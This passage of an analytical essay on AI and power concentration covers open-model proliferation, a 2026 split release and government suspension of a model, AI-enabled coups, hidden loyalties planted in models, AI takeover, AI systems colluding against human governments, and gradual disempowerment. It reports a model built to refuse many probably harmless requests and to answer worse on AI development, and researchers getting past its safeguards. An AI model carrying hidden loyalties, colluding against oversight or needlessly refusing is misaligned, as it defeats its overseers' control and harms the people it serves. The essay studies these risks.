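Developments in 2026 gave both sides some evidence. Attacks by people using AI agents rose sharply in the autumn. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. It found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Open models contributed to the attacks, but closed models did too, so keeping weights secret would not have been enough to stop them.

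Open models are also becoming harder to do without. The Republican chairs of two US House committees reported in November that American companies large and small were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, capable and easy to adapt. They considered this a security risk and warned that removing the models would take years. The same models let a small firm, or a poor country with some hardware, use AI without any American company's permission.

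Developers have tried to give defenders a head start instead. In April 2026 Anthropic offered a preview of Claude Mythos, a model with strong cyber abilities, only to selected government and technology partners, so that companies maintaining critical infrastructure could fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers found them. An egalitarian can accept this unequal access if the head start is short and protects everyone's electricity and bank accounts, just as they can accept vaccinating nurses first. They can still object that a private company chose who counted as a defender.

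On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both have the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos has fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for cyber defence. Splitting a release this way can give everyone most of a model's benefits without its most dangerous abilities. The drawback for ordinary users is that Anthropic deliberately made Fable refuse many requests that were probably harmless. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a news analysis, reports that Fable was also designed to give worse answers about how to build powerful AI.

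Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5.21 pm, took effect at once and did not explain the security concern in detail. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this the first time a government's intervention led to the suspension of general access to a model.

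The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit. Anthropic then trained a filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that during the same weeks OpenAI, at the government's request, released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small set of approved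 customers.

Most of what the public knows about the dispute comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the danger look small. The government had not published its order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* analysed it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the restriction did little for safety, because attackers could have used Kimi instead. The case still shows that a company can withdraw a model within hours if the model runs on the company's own servers. Nobody could have withdrawn Kimi, because its weights were already on other people's computers.

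For an egalitarian, the form of the restriction is as troubling as its extent. It sorted people by nationality rather than by how dangerous they were, so it legally barred a nurse in Nairobi but not an American criminal. It also rested on an official's unpublished decision. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set by law and based on technical facts. Such a process would let people contest restrictions while still allowing governments to impose them.

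Closed models can also spread if someone steals their weights. Landymore reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to improve the security of its weights. A policy of keeping AGI in few hands would depend on keeping its weights secure for as long as it remained dangerous.

### From present models to AGI

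The record so far is limited evidence about AGI. None of OpenAI's billion or so users has caused a global catastrophe with its models, which shows that the chance per user has been tiny. But if each user had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be 63 per cent, and more than a third of years would still pass without one. Several years without a catastrophe are better evidence, but only about models with similar abilities. If no model can yet guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, the good behaviour of a billion users does not show what they would do with a model that could.

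Ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all of the attacks in 2026, which is reassuring, but those attacks used known methods. An AGI might find methods that nobody has prepared for. The Fable dispute is weak evidence of danger, because a government's alarm about a model doesn't show that the model was dangerous, let alone that its successors will be.

Present models are better evidence of how fast capabilities spread. If open-weight models stay only months behind the best public models in cyber capability, defenders will have less than a year from when a dangerous ability first appears to when it can run on computers that nobody supervises. They can repair software in that time, but they could hardly vaccinate the world. The delay would be longer if developers kept their strongest models private, and shorter if someone stole the weights.

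A lag of a few months could also leave a larger gap in capability once AI speeds up AI research. If progress became ten times as fast, a six-month lag would be equivalent to a five-year lag at today's pace. The leader could then probably defend everyone against attackers with older models. It could also attack everyone with little fear of resistance, and people with access only to older models would have to trust it not to.

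## Seizure of power by those who control AI

If only a few people controlled AGI, nobody would need to fear what a billion strangers might do with it, but everyone would have to fear what those few might do. They might use it to take over a country, and perhaps then the world. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes a detailed case that this is a serious danger even in established democracies. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI.)

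### Rulers who need nobody

The argument has five steps:

1. No ruler can govern alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to produce the wealth that pays for both.
2. These people can refuse, stall, strike or change sides, so a ruler has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate.
3. Advanced AI could do their work, and the people in charge of it could make it loyal to a single person.
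4. One person or a small group could then seize a state without persuading anybody and keep it without anybody's support.
5. If the opportunity lasts long enough, somebody will take it, and the result could be catastrophic.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are writing about AI that surpasses the best human experts in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons research, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. The third step does not hold for current systems.

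History supports the second step. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely experienced even an attempt. Forethought attributes this to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and their expectation that other soldiers are loyal too. The expectation matters because few people want to join a coup they expect to fail, so plotters try to make success look inevitable.

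To illustrate how much protection refusal can give, suppose a coup needs ten military units, and each commander independently has an even chance of going along with it. The chance that all ten units take part is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. If obedient machines replaced five of the units, the chance would be about 3 per cent. With eight replaced it would be 25 per cent, and with all ten it would be 100 per cent. A country could therefore automate half of these units with little apparent effect, then lose almost all of its protection by automating the rest. Real commanders watch one another, so their choices are not independent, and a coup that seems to be winning gains support quickly. Plotters also do not need the whole army, and some past coups succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

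People can resist after a coup, for example by going on strike, but a ruler with AI workers could ignore them. The ruler could even replace the people who helped with the coup once AI could do their work, so anyone invited to join such a plot would have good reason to refuse.

Money is another way in which rulers depend on the ruled. Governments that live on oil revenue are often less accountable than governments that live on their citizens' taxes, and a government that lived on the profits of AI companies might go the same way. (People could lose influence like this without any coup, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue.)

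The weakest part of the argument is the claim that AI would obey where people would refuse. Soldiers and officials have carried out terrible orders throughout history, so human refusal is an unreliable check. Engineers might be able to train AI to refuse unlawful orders more consistently than a frightened conscript. Forethought does not expect AI to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default. It predicts pressure to make AI follow the law, established rules and ethical norms, as well as close scrutiny of the systems that armies and governments use. The argument therefore depends on who decides what the AI is loyal to and whether anyone else can verify that loyalty.

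### Loyalty and access

Some AI systems might be openly loyal to the head of an institution. Leaders have reasons to want this even if they aren't planning a coup. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief can plausibly insist that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which takes priority if the two conflict.

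That question is hard to settle even with time and good will. If a president and a court disagree about whether an order is legal, an AI that always sides with the president removes a check on power, but one that refuses whenever there is doubt could paralyse a legitimate government in a war. People may also be reluctant to let a machine decide constitutional disputes, and may prefer one that does as it is told.

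Loyal AI could help a leader seize power long before it replaced any soldiers. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could investigate every opponent's taxes, permits and old emails while leaving supporters alone. Each investigation might be lawful, so an official or an AI trained only to obey the law would have no ground for refusing.

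Other systems might have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve their institution while working for somebody else. Forethought thinks executives of AI companies are best placed to arrange this, especially once AI does most of the research and few employees see how the company makes new models. If one generation of models helped to build the next, it could pass the loyalty on, and armies and ministries might later buy the new models without knowing about it.

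Researchers have shown that a model can be trained to conceal a goal until certain conditions arise, but the deception in these experiments is basic and easy to detect. In 2025 Forethought judged that hiding a loyalty in a prominent system would be very difficult. The danger depends on whether concealment improves faster than detection, which nobody knows. Outside auditors would be at a disadvantage if they had weaker AI than the company they audited, or if the company let them see only part of its data.

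A few people with exclusive access to the best AI systems could gain a dangerous advantage even if no army or ministry used AI. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert. A leader with sole access to these copies would be far better than any opponent at planning campaigns, finding legal loopholes and developing weapons. If everybody had similar help, they could keep one another in check.

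Developers could restrict access to advanced AI for good reasons, such as fear of misuse, but a chief executive may be able to demand an exemption. Anthropic's decision to give Claude Mythos only to selected partners protected people from criminals, but if such decisions became routine, fewer and fewer people would have access to the strongest AI. Measures against proliferation can therefore increase the risk of a coup.

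The dangers also reinforce one another. AI systems that do research and openly obey a chief executive could build hidden loyalties into later models without any human seeing it, and exclusive access to the best AI would make those loyalties harder for outsiders to find. Forethought illustrates this with a fictional American project in 2030. Its director replaces the human researchers with AI that answers only to him. He then fears that the Pentagon will misuse his work, so he makes all later systems secretly loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director uses the army's robots to depose the president. The director does not set out to seize power, and at each stage he can tell himself that he is preventing something worse. The story shows how such a coup might happen, but it does not show how likely one is, and it requires every check on the director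 to fail.

### Coups and AI takeover

People in AI safety have worried for longer about AI seizing power for itself than about people using AI to seize power. *AI-enabled coups*, a post that introduced the Forethought study on the forum LessWrong, points out that the two scenarios are similar. In both, people build superhuman AI and it seizes power, either to pursue its own goals (an AI takeover) or on behalf of a small group that controls it (an AI-enabled coup). Anyone who believes that AI could overpower a government in a takeover should believe it could also do so in a coup. Those who doubt that AI will develop its own goals may still fear a coup, because some people clearly want power.

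Several precautions would reduce both dangers, such as testing models for hidden goals and monitoring what they do inside a company. But preventing one danger might make the other more likely, and readers of the post argued about this. One reader supposed that a human takeover would destroy 10 per cent of the future's value but end the race that makes AI takeover likely, while an AI takeover would destroy nearly all of that value. If the chance of an AI takeover is otherwise 20 per cent, the expected value of the future is about 80 per cent of its potential without a human takeover and 90 per cent with one. On these assumptions, a human takeover is an improvement whenever the chance of an AI takeover would otherwise be above about 10 per cent.

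The reply was that coups and AI takeovers are not independent. To seize power, a plotter has to trust AI with little human supervision, because most people would oppose the plot. If the AI then hands power to the plotter, it was probably safe already, and without the coup there would have been no takeover of either kind. In the example, the coup would have reduced the value of the future from 100 per cent to 90. If the AI is not safe, the plotter has given it an easy opportunity to take power itself. This reply removes most of the supposed benefit of a coup. Another participant suggested that AI with its own goals might keep a human leader in office for as long as the leader was useful, and that for some time nobody, including the leader, could tell whether the leader or the AI had taken power.

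### Estimates of the risk

In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November, a writer posting as nonplus estimates a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend.

Scenarios in which a head of government takes part make up most of the estimate. Two routes contribute more than any others. In one, an autocracy gets ahead of democratic countries in AI, and in the other, a democracy's elected leader teams up with a leading AI company. Routes in which company leaders act without a head of government add up to only about 8 per cent. A company would have to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

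These two routes call for opposite policies. An autocracy can overtake its rivals without a coup, because its ruler already controls the state and only has to gain an advantage over other countries. Safeguards against coups in democracies would not stop this, and they could make it more likely if they slowed the democracies down. But a democracy that tried to win the AI race by bringing its government and its best AI company closer together would make a coup at home easier.

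The 23 per cent figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that its developers make it obedient. Someone who gives the first an 80 per cent chance, and the second a 50 per cent chance if the first happens, should put the risk from this scenario at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23, or about 9 per cent. The limit of 25 people also leaves out rule by a somewhat larger group, such as a party leadership of a hundred.

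The numbers rest largely on judgement. Nonplus gives wide ranges and describes them as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model, whose inputs are also gut estimates. Such a model can stop a forecaster from holding inconsistent beliefs, but it adds no evidence. The ordering of the routes is more useful than the total because others can examine the reason for it, which is that governments can restrain companies more easily than anyone can restrain governments.

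In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from many countries about 24 risks, including a related danger, in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers, over three rounds. For each risk, the experts judged how likely each level of harm was over the next five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

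If governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts expected power centralisation to be among the five most severe risks. The others were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, and false information. Dangerous capabilities had an average severity of 3.49 and a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe. If society took practical precautions, the experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent for only five risks, including power centralisation. The chance for competition between developers fell from 16.6 per cent to below 10 per cent. The experts apparently think that precautions would reduce the risk from power centralisation less than the risk from competition.

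The percentages are less reliable than the ranking. The financial threshold for a catastrophe is low, since a single large hurricane can cause more than $100 billion of damage. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not match, and that lasting authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The experts also gave every one of the 24 risks more than a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe even with precautions. If the risks were independent, these estimates would imply at least a 78 per cent chance of some catastrophe within five years. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but the experts may also have found it hard to give low numbers.

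This study also cannot confirm the figure of 23 per cent, because it covers the next five years rather than the whole century, and because power centralisation can do great damage without leaving the future in the hands of 25 people. It does show that a large and varied group of specialists takes the danger about as seriously as weapons and cyberattacks.

### The trade-off in making AI obedient

The estimate by nonplus assumes that AI obeys its controllers, which is the goal of much alignment work. In *Symbiosis, not alignment* (2023), the philosopher Simon Friederich argues that achieving this goal would create a catastrophic risk of its own, because intent-aligned AGI would concentrate power in the hands of its operators. Friederich believes that someone would almost certainly exploit that power eventually, and that the result could be human extinction or a permanent dystopia.

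The philosophers Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung call this a trade-off in *Misalignment or Misuse?* (2025). They consider misaligned AGI a catastrophic risk, but think aligned AGI would also create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by people. To see roughly how the two risks combine, suppose that disobedient AGI has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe (a figure chosen only for illustration) and that obedient AGI has a 23 per cent chance of leaving a tiny group in control.

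| Chance that AGI is obedient | Risk from disobedient AGI | Risk from its controllers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 11.5% | 36.5% |
| 90% | 5% | 20.7% | 25.7% |
| 100% | 0% | 23% | 23% |

Better alignment reduces the total risk in this example, so the trade-off is no reason to stop working on alignment. But better alignment cannot bring the total below 23 per cent, and as it improves, the share of the risk that comes from the controllers rises from under a third to all of it. If obedient AGI were more dangerous than disobedient AGI, better alignment would increase the total risk. Someone who thinks that AI is unlikely to turn against people, but that people are very likely to abuse it, should expect this.

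Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that some approaches to alignment could in principle reduce the risk from misaligned AI without increasing the risk of misuse, for example by producing an AI that does what its users want but refuses to help anyone seize power. But they find that many current techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it follow harmful instructions more reliably. They therefore place their hopes in models that are harder to misuse, methods of controlling AI that work even if it is misaligned, and above all good governance.

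Friederich proposes a more radical solution, in which liberal democracies that decide to allow AGI could let it develop over generations as a social project. The resulting AGI would obey no operator and would live in mutually beneficial symbiosis with people. A plotter could not gain control of it by replacing its operator, because it would have none, and no officeholder could order it to rule.

The symbiosis proposal is vague, because it describes a good relationship without explaining how engineers would produce it or how anyone could tell that they had. It would also take generations, while companies and governments are competing over months. A country that took the slow path might find that an autocracy had already built obedient AGI, which is one of the largest routes in nonplus's estimate. AGI that obeys nobody could also become a ruler itself. People who object to a friendly superintelligence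 because nobody could contest its decisions would object to this AGI for the same reason.

Mistakes would also be hard to correct in any AI that acts on its own values. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that if those values turn out to be terrible, people are stuck with them, whereas they can give new instructions to an AI that obeys. Another reader answered that some values are unavoidable, since a model that refuses to help with a bomb or a coup already acts on something besides its user's wishes. As models grow more capable and plotters' deceptions more elaborate, a model will need more judgement of its own to keep refusing.

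Friederich discusses whether obedient AGI could be a temporary step towards symbiosis. That would make errors easier to correct at first, but it would require the operators to give up their power later. They would have the same opportunity to keep that power as the controllers in Forethought's scenarios, and a better excuse, because they could always say the AGI was not ready.

A more modest course is to keep AI obedient in nearly everything but make it refuse a short list of acts, such as building a hidden loyalty into another model or helping to suspend a legislature unlawfully. People could still correct such an AI for most purposes. But the institutions around the AI, as much as its engineers, would have to stop a leader from training the refusals away.

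### Power that its holder does not abuse

The last step of the argument was that somebody will use the opportunity and that the result could be catastrophic. But a controller might hold enormous power for years without doing harm. On one view, then, concentration is at most a danger, just as having the means to commit a crime is not a crime. Stead and Hobbs similarly count a case as extreme power concentration only if the group uses its power to disempower most people.

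That concession still leaves a serious danger, and its size depends on how the risk changes over time. Friederich's claim that someone would almost certainly abuse the power is right if the annual risk stays roughly constant. Even a small risk adds up over centuries, and a good controller eventually dies or retires and leaves the power to somebody else. The claim is wrong if the risk falls fast enough. Suppose the chance of abuse is 1 per cent a year in the first decade and halves every decade as the controller shares power or accepts legal limits. The total chance then levels off at about 18 per cent, however long the arrangement lasts. The risk does not fall in this way if the controller keeps unlimited power and only promises to use it well.

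How people gain control also affects how they are likely to use it. Suppose one leader in ten would seize absolute power if it were safe. Everyone who seizes power then belongs to that tenth, so the decency of the rest is no evidence of how a successful plotter would rule. An agreed and lawful arrangement might select better people. The case against concentration is therefore stronger when a few people have seized control than when others have entrusted it to them.

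For a relational egalitarian, even a controller who never abuses power does wrong by holding everyone else at their mercy. That is an objection of a different kind. It can justify opposing the arrangement, but calling it a catastrophe would put a contented population under a restrained ruler in the same class as a population that has died in a war. (How bad permanent rule would be depends on what the rulers want and on how long they last.)

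### Who could stop a seizure of power

Many suspicious people would be watching any plotters. Rival companies watch one another, governments watch companies, and legislators and journalists watch governments. Nonplus gives company leaders a fairly small chance of success because of this scrutiny. Companies are also far from dominating the world economy. Hadshar notes that no company earns as much as 1 per cent of the world's income, and no country earns more than a quarter.

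Detecting an attempt to seize power would help less against a head of government, who commands the agencies responsible for detecting it. A leader could also gain power in public through many small, apparently legal steps, while opponents argued about which step to resist. Others might see the danger and still do nothing because each expected the rest to give in.

It may also become difficult for a government to detect a company's misconduct without good AI. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, compares this to policing, where officers need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already need AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers use them, and armies may come to depend on AI to defend against other armies' AI. If the only AI good enough to examine a company's models came from that company, the government's oversight would depend on the company's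 honesty.

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, thinks that many people in AI safety greatly underestimate how hard it is to seize military power, and that national security officials are likely to dismiss dramatic stories of takeover. Steckler is criticizing scenarios in which rogue AI overthrows governments, so the argument applies only partly to coups. It applies best to a company that would have to build an army in secret, because factories, fuel and test sites are visible, and clever planning can't speed up physical steps such as the setting of concrete.

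A president who wanted to stay in office for ever would face few of these obstacles, because the president already commands the army, the police and the budget by law. The president would need to keep soldiers and police obedient after the orders became unlawful, and AI that cannot refuse would help most with this. The many successful coups of the last century also show that people can take over a state when enough of the armed forces cooperate.

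Taking over the world would be harder than taking over one country. The leader of a coup in one country would still face other nuclear powers, and could dominate them only with a very large lead in AI. Forethought considers this possible if AI progress becomes extremely fast in the country where the coup takes place. Doubts about such rapid progress therefore weaken the claim that a small group could rule the world much more than the claim that it could rule one country.

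The doubts about feasibility are strongest for secret plots by companies at today's pace of progress, and weakest for elected leaders who use the state's own AI to subvert its constitution. In both cases, the doubts are much weaker if one side gains AI that nobody else can match or examine. Cotra says the leading companies are within a few months of one another. While several companies remain that close, a government that distrusts one company's AI can use another's to check it.

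## Balance of power among many AGIs

Companies that check one another's AI resemble states in a balance of power, where no state can dominate because the others would join forces against it. Many people who oppose a single AGI hope that a similar balance would form among several. For that hope to be justified, three things have to be true:

- the AGIs stay close enough in strength that none can defeat the rest;
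- they do not join forces against people;
- the balance protects people who control no AGI as well as those who do.

### How a small lead grows

Suppose two companies follow the same path and one is always L months ahead. If the capability of AI doubles every d months, the leader's AI is stronger by a factor of

R = 2^(L/d)

| Capability doubles every | 1-month lead | 3-month lead | 6-month lead |
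|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 64 |

Capability here means something people can count, such as the amount of research an AI workforce completes in a day. If the leading company has 1.2 times the capability of the second, the gap is like 120 soldiers against 100, and the smaller side might still win with better luck or terrain. A factor of 8 is like 800 against 100. The ratio can grow from 1.2 to 8 while the second company stays the same number of days behind, so a balance could collapse without any company slowing down or making a mistake.

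The factor stays the same as long as the doubling time does. If AI speeds up AI research, the doubling time shrinks and growth becomes super-exponential, meaning the growth rate keeps rising. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a toy example in which an economy grows as e^(t²), where t is time, and the leader is one unit of time ahead. The leader's economy is then e^(2t + 1) times as large as its rival's, or about 2.7 times at the start, 20 times after one unit of time and 150 times after two.

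Cotra applies this reasoning to AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for about two years, but if AI greatly accelerated research, a lead of a few months could make one company's AI vastly more powerful than all the others. Police and armies that needed AI to defend people against AI would then have only one adequate supplier, so in Cotra's example people would have to rely on Claude to protect them from Claude. If the company had trained its AI to obey the chief executive, the AIs working for the government would secretly serve that executive. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and develop weapons that threatened the American military.

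Cotra thinks this outcome depends heavily on how fast AI improves. One reader of the essay thought the government would be more likely to nationalise the companies, partly or completely, before any became that strong. Nationalisation would protect the state but also replace several controllers with one.

Davidson argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (2025) that a country could pull ahead without attacking anyone. According to Forethought, super-exponential growth that lasted long enough could give the leading country more than 99 per cent of world output, but only if it tried hard to outgrow the others. Davidson's analysis covers the economics, not whether other countries would respond with force. Nuclear powers might well do so if they saw their share of the world economy shrinking to a hundredth, and the balance of power would then end in war.

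Costs could also reduce the number of competitors. In *All Watched Over*, Boaz Barak compares today's AI systems to the IBM mainframes of the 1960s, which critics hated as instruments of the military and big business. Hobbyists in California helped to replace the mainframes with small, cheap machines such as the Apple II. AI is instead moving towards larger data centres, because developers make it more intelligent by adding computing power, data and electricity. Barak worries that the few organisations able to pay for this could capture all the economic value AI creates, and that concentration could be the "default path". But he doesn't think it is inevitable, since legislators and institutions can choose to give up some efficiency for the sake of people's autonomy.

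### Whether a leader could stay ahead

Two years of close competition suggest that no company has found a method that its rivals could not soon match. This record is weaker evidence about the future, because a lag of a few months matters more when progress is fast. In one Epoch AI test, models reason about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. Open-weight models trail by about seven months, which at that pace is equivalent to about 36 points. On Epoch AI's general index, by contrast, the average lag of open models in early 2026 was about as large as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which few people would expect to be decisive in a conflict.

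Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs, companies study one another's products, and developers train models on their rivals' output. Ideas would spread less if AI did most of the research, because fewer people would know the secrets. They would spread even less if the leader kept its best model private, because rivals could not train on its output.

A more dependable limit is that rapid growth has to end. Suppose capability doubles every month for a year and then stops at some physical limit. A company three months behind is eight times weaker for that year, but it draws level three months after the leader stops. The leader's advantage is therefore temporary unless it does something lasting in the meantime. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several things it might do:

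- buy up rare minerals and the best sites for power stations before others see their value;
- build huge solar farms on the high seas or in space, where ownership is unclear;
- file patents on an unprecedented scale;
- use its influence to write regulations that favour it.

Most of these steps are slower and more visible than training a model, so governments would have some chance to prevent them. But a government might not want to stop its country's leading company from seizing resources that a foreign rival could otherwise take.

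Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that a singleton, or single dominant agent, would not hold together even if one emerged. A ruler's values rest on assumptions about the world that the ruler's own success makes outdated. A large system must also divide its work among parts, such as military branches, industries and cities, and each part acquires interests of its own. A singleton has no outside enemy to give its parts a reason to cooperate. Even copies of one AI in different data centres might fight each other. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked for AI designs that could prove to one another that they would cooperate. The essay reports that they failed, and suggests that the limits on what any formal system can prove about itself may make the task impossible.

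This argument shows at most that perfect unity is impossible. Empires have lasted for centuries with quarrelling provinces, and a singleton in Bostrom's sense can contain many agents that disagree. The collapse of a singleton also would not necessarily help the people it had ruled. If it broke up after fifty years, they would have lost fifty years of freedom and might then be caught in a civil war between superintelligent factions.

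### Cooperation among AI systems

Cotra thinks AI systems might conspire with different systems, though this should be even harder if they cannot rely on copies of themselves. In the world Cotra describes, every army depends on AI for protection against other armies' AI. Developers train all these systems in broadly similar ways, and the training could give them incentives to undermine human control. The AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries might then help each other disempower both governments, as they do in the scenario *AI 2027*. Even without a shared goal, both systems would gain from a deal if each could get half the world by cooperating and almost nothing by obeying its government.

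Whether several AGIs are safer than one therefore depends on how likely they are to fail together. Suppose each of five AGIs has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned, and that if most of them are aligned, they can stop the rest.

| Cause of misalignment | Chance that at least three of the five are misaligned |
|---|---|
| Independent flaws | 0.9% |
| A shared flaw accounts for half of each system's risk | 5% |
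| A shared flaw accounts for all of it | 10% |

Having five AGIs reduces the danger to less than a tenth of what it would be with one if their flaws are independent, but the other four add no protection if all five fully share a flaw. In the earlier calculation about open access, shared flaws reduced the danger, because any one AGI could cause a catastrophe and sharing flaws made it more likely that none would. Here people rely on some systems to stop others, so they need systems that fail at different times and for different reasons.

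Undesirable traits can spread from one company's AI models to another's. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes behaved as a moody, even hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and these texts became training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that other companies' models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, easily fall into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and companies now usually adjust their products to keep it from appearing. The case is evidence that different companies' models can pick up a personality from the same public texts, but not that they would pick up a hidden goal of overthrowing governments.

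A conspiracy would also be risky for the AI that proposed it. If one system in ten is misaligned and the flaws are independent, a misaligned system that approaches another at random has a 90 per cent chance of choosing an aligned one, which might report it. But if it knows that its flaw comes from a method all developers use, it can expect the others to be misaligned too. Shared training therefore makes AI systems more likely to fail together and better able to find partners. Companies could reduce the danger by using different data and methods, but competition pushes them to copy whatever works best.

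### People who own no AGI

Suppose five companies own equally strong AGIs, each AGI obeys its owner, and no owner can defeat the others. The owners are then safe from one another, but they may have no reason to protect anyone else.

The economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well today, largely because they cannot function without people, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. People earn money by producing things for one another, and their spending determines what companies produce. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. People also exert influence more visibly, through voting, strikes and boycotts.

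Gradual disempowerment is the loss of people's influence as AI replaces them, and it can happen even if no AI seeks power. A company that insists on human workers and managers loses business to one that does not, and a country that insists on them falls behind its rivals. The change can begin before AI is good enough to do a job. If people expect AI to take over accountancy in ten years, students and employers have less reason to invest in accountancy training, and the resulting shortage of accountants speeds up automation.

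Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe form of disempowerment. In the milder form, people live comfortably on investments or state payments, but a growing share of the economy no longer responds to what they want. In the more severe form, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Food and housing could become unaffordable even while AI supplied abundant entertainment for almost nothing.

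Culture could lose a safeguard too. Beliefs that ruined the communities holding them have tended to die out with those communities. But an ideology spread by AI could survive without human followers, so there would be less to limit the harm it did to people.

The state might make up for lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then need the government's payments to live, while the government would no longer need their taxes. People who had already lost their bargaining power over employers could lose their power over politicians too.

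Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare this situation to that of countries that depend on oil or minerals. Such countries often neglect their people because educating them adds little to the government's revenue. Drago and Laine expect AI to create a stronger version of this incentive. Oil runs out, and oil states still need some workers and soldiers, but AI would keep improving and could replace those people.

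Resource-rich countries have fared very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received around $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell only from 263 to 109. Norway, which was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, now has a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

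A government can still treat people well when the economy doesn't need most of them, but something other than economic need has to make it do so. Norway's voters could already hold their government to account before the oil money arrived. Drago and Laine accept that fear of revolt has led some Gulf monarchies to build welfare states, but they doubt it would sway rulers who have AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones.

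Competition among AGI owners can make generosity harder. Suppose each of the five companies doubles in size every year by reinvesting all its profits. If one of them instead spends a tenth of its profits on people who produce nothing for it, it grows by 90 per cent a year. It is three-fifths as large as each of its rivals after ten years, and a thirteenth as large after fifty. A single controller could spend the same tenth for ever without falling behind anyone. Countries face the same difficulty. Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxed its AI companies to pay for a universal income could lose ground to countries that did not.

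People without an AGI could thus do worse under five competing owners than under one generous ruler, though they would do better than under one cruel ruler if some of the five were kind and strong enough to help. Having many AGIs does not by itself give many people power. If four of the companies remained equally strong, the Herfindahl index would still indicate about four effective owners even if everyone else had lost all economic influence.

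### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Davidson makes several objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes he describes as very rough. He agrees that people would stop earning wages, but points out that someone would still own the companies, chips and land. If AI systems own nothing, all income goes to human owners, who could have AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax those wages heavily. On this view, economic power would become concentrated in a small fraction of humanity, but humanity as a whole would not lose it.

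Davidson also doubts that competition would ruin the owners themselves. Only a few dozen people might control the leading states and companies. Aligned AI could warn them that they were heading for disaster and help them reach an agreement. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. He guesses that everybody losing power even after alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

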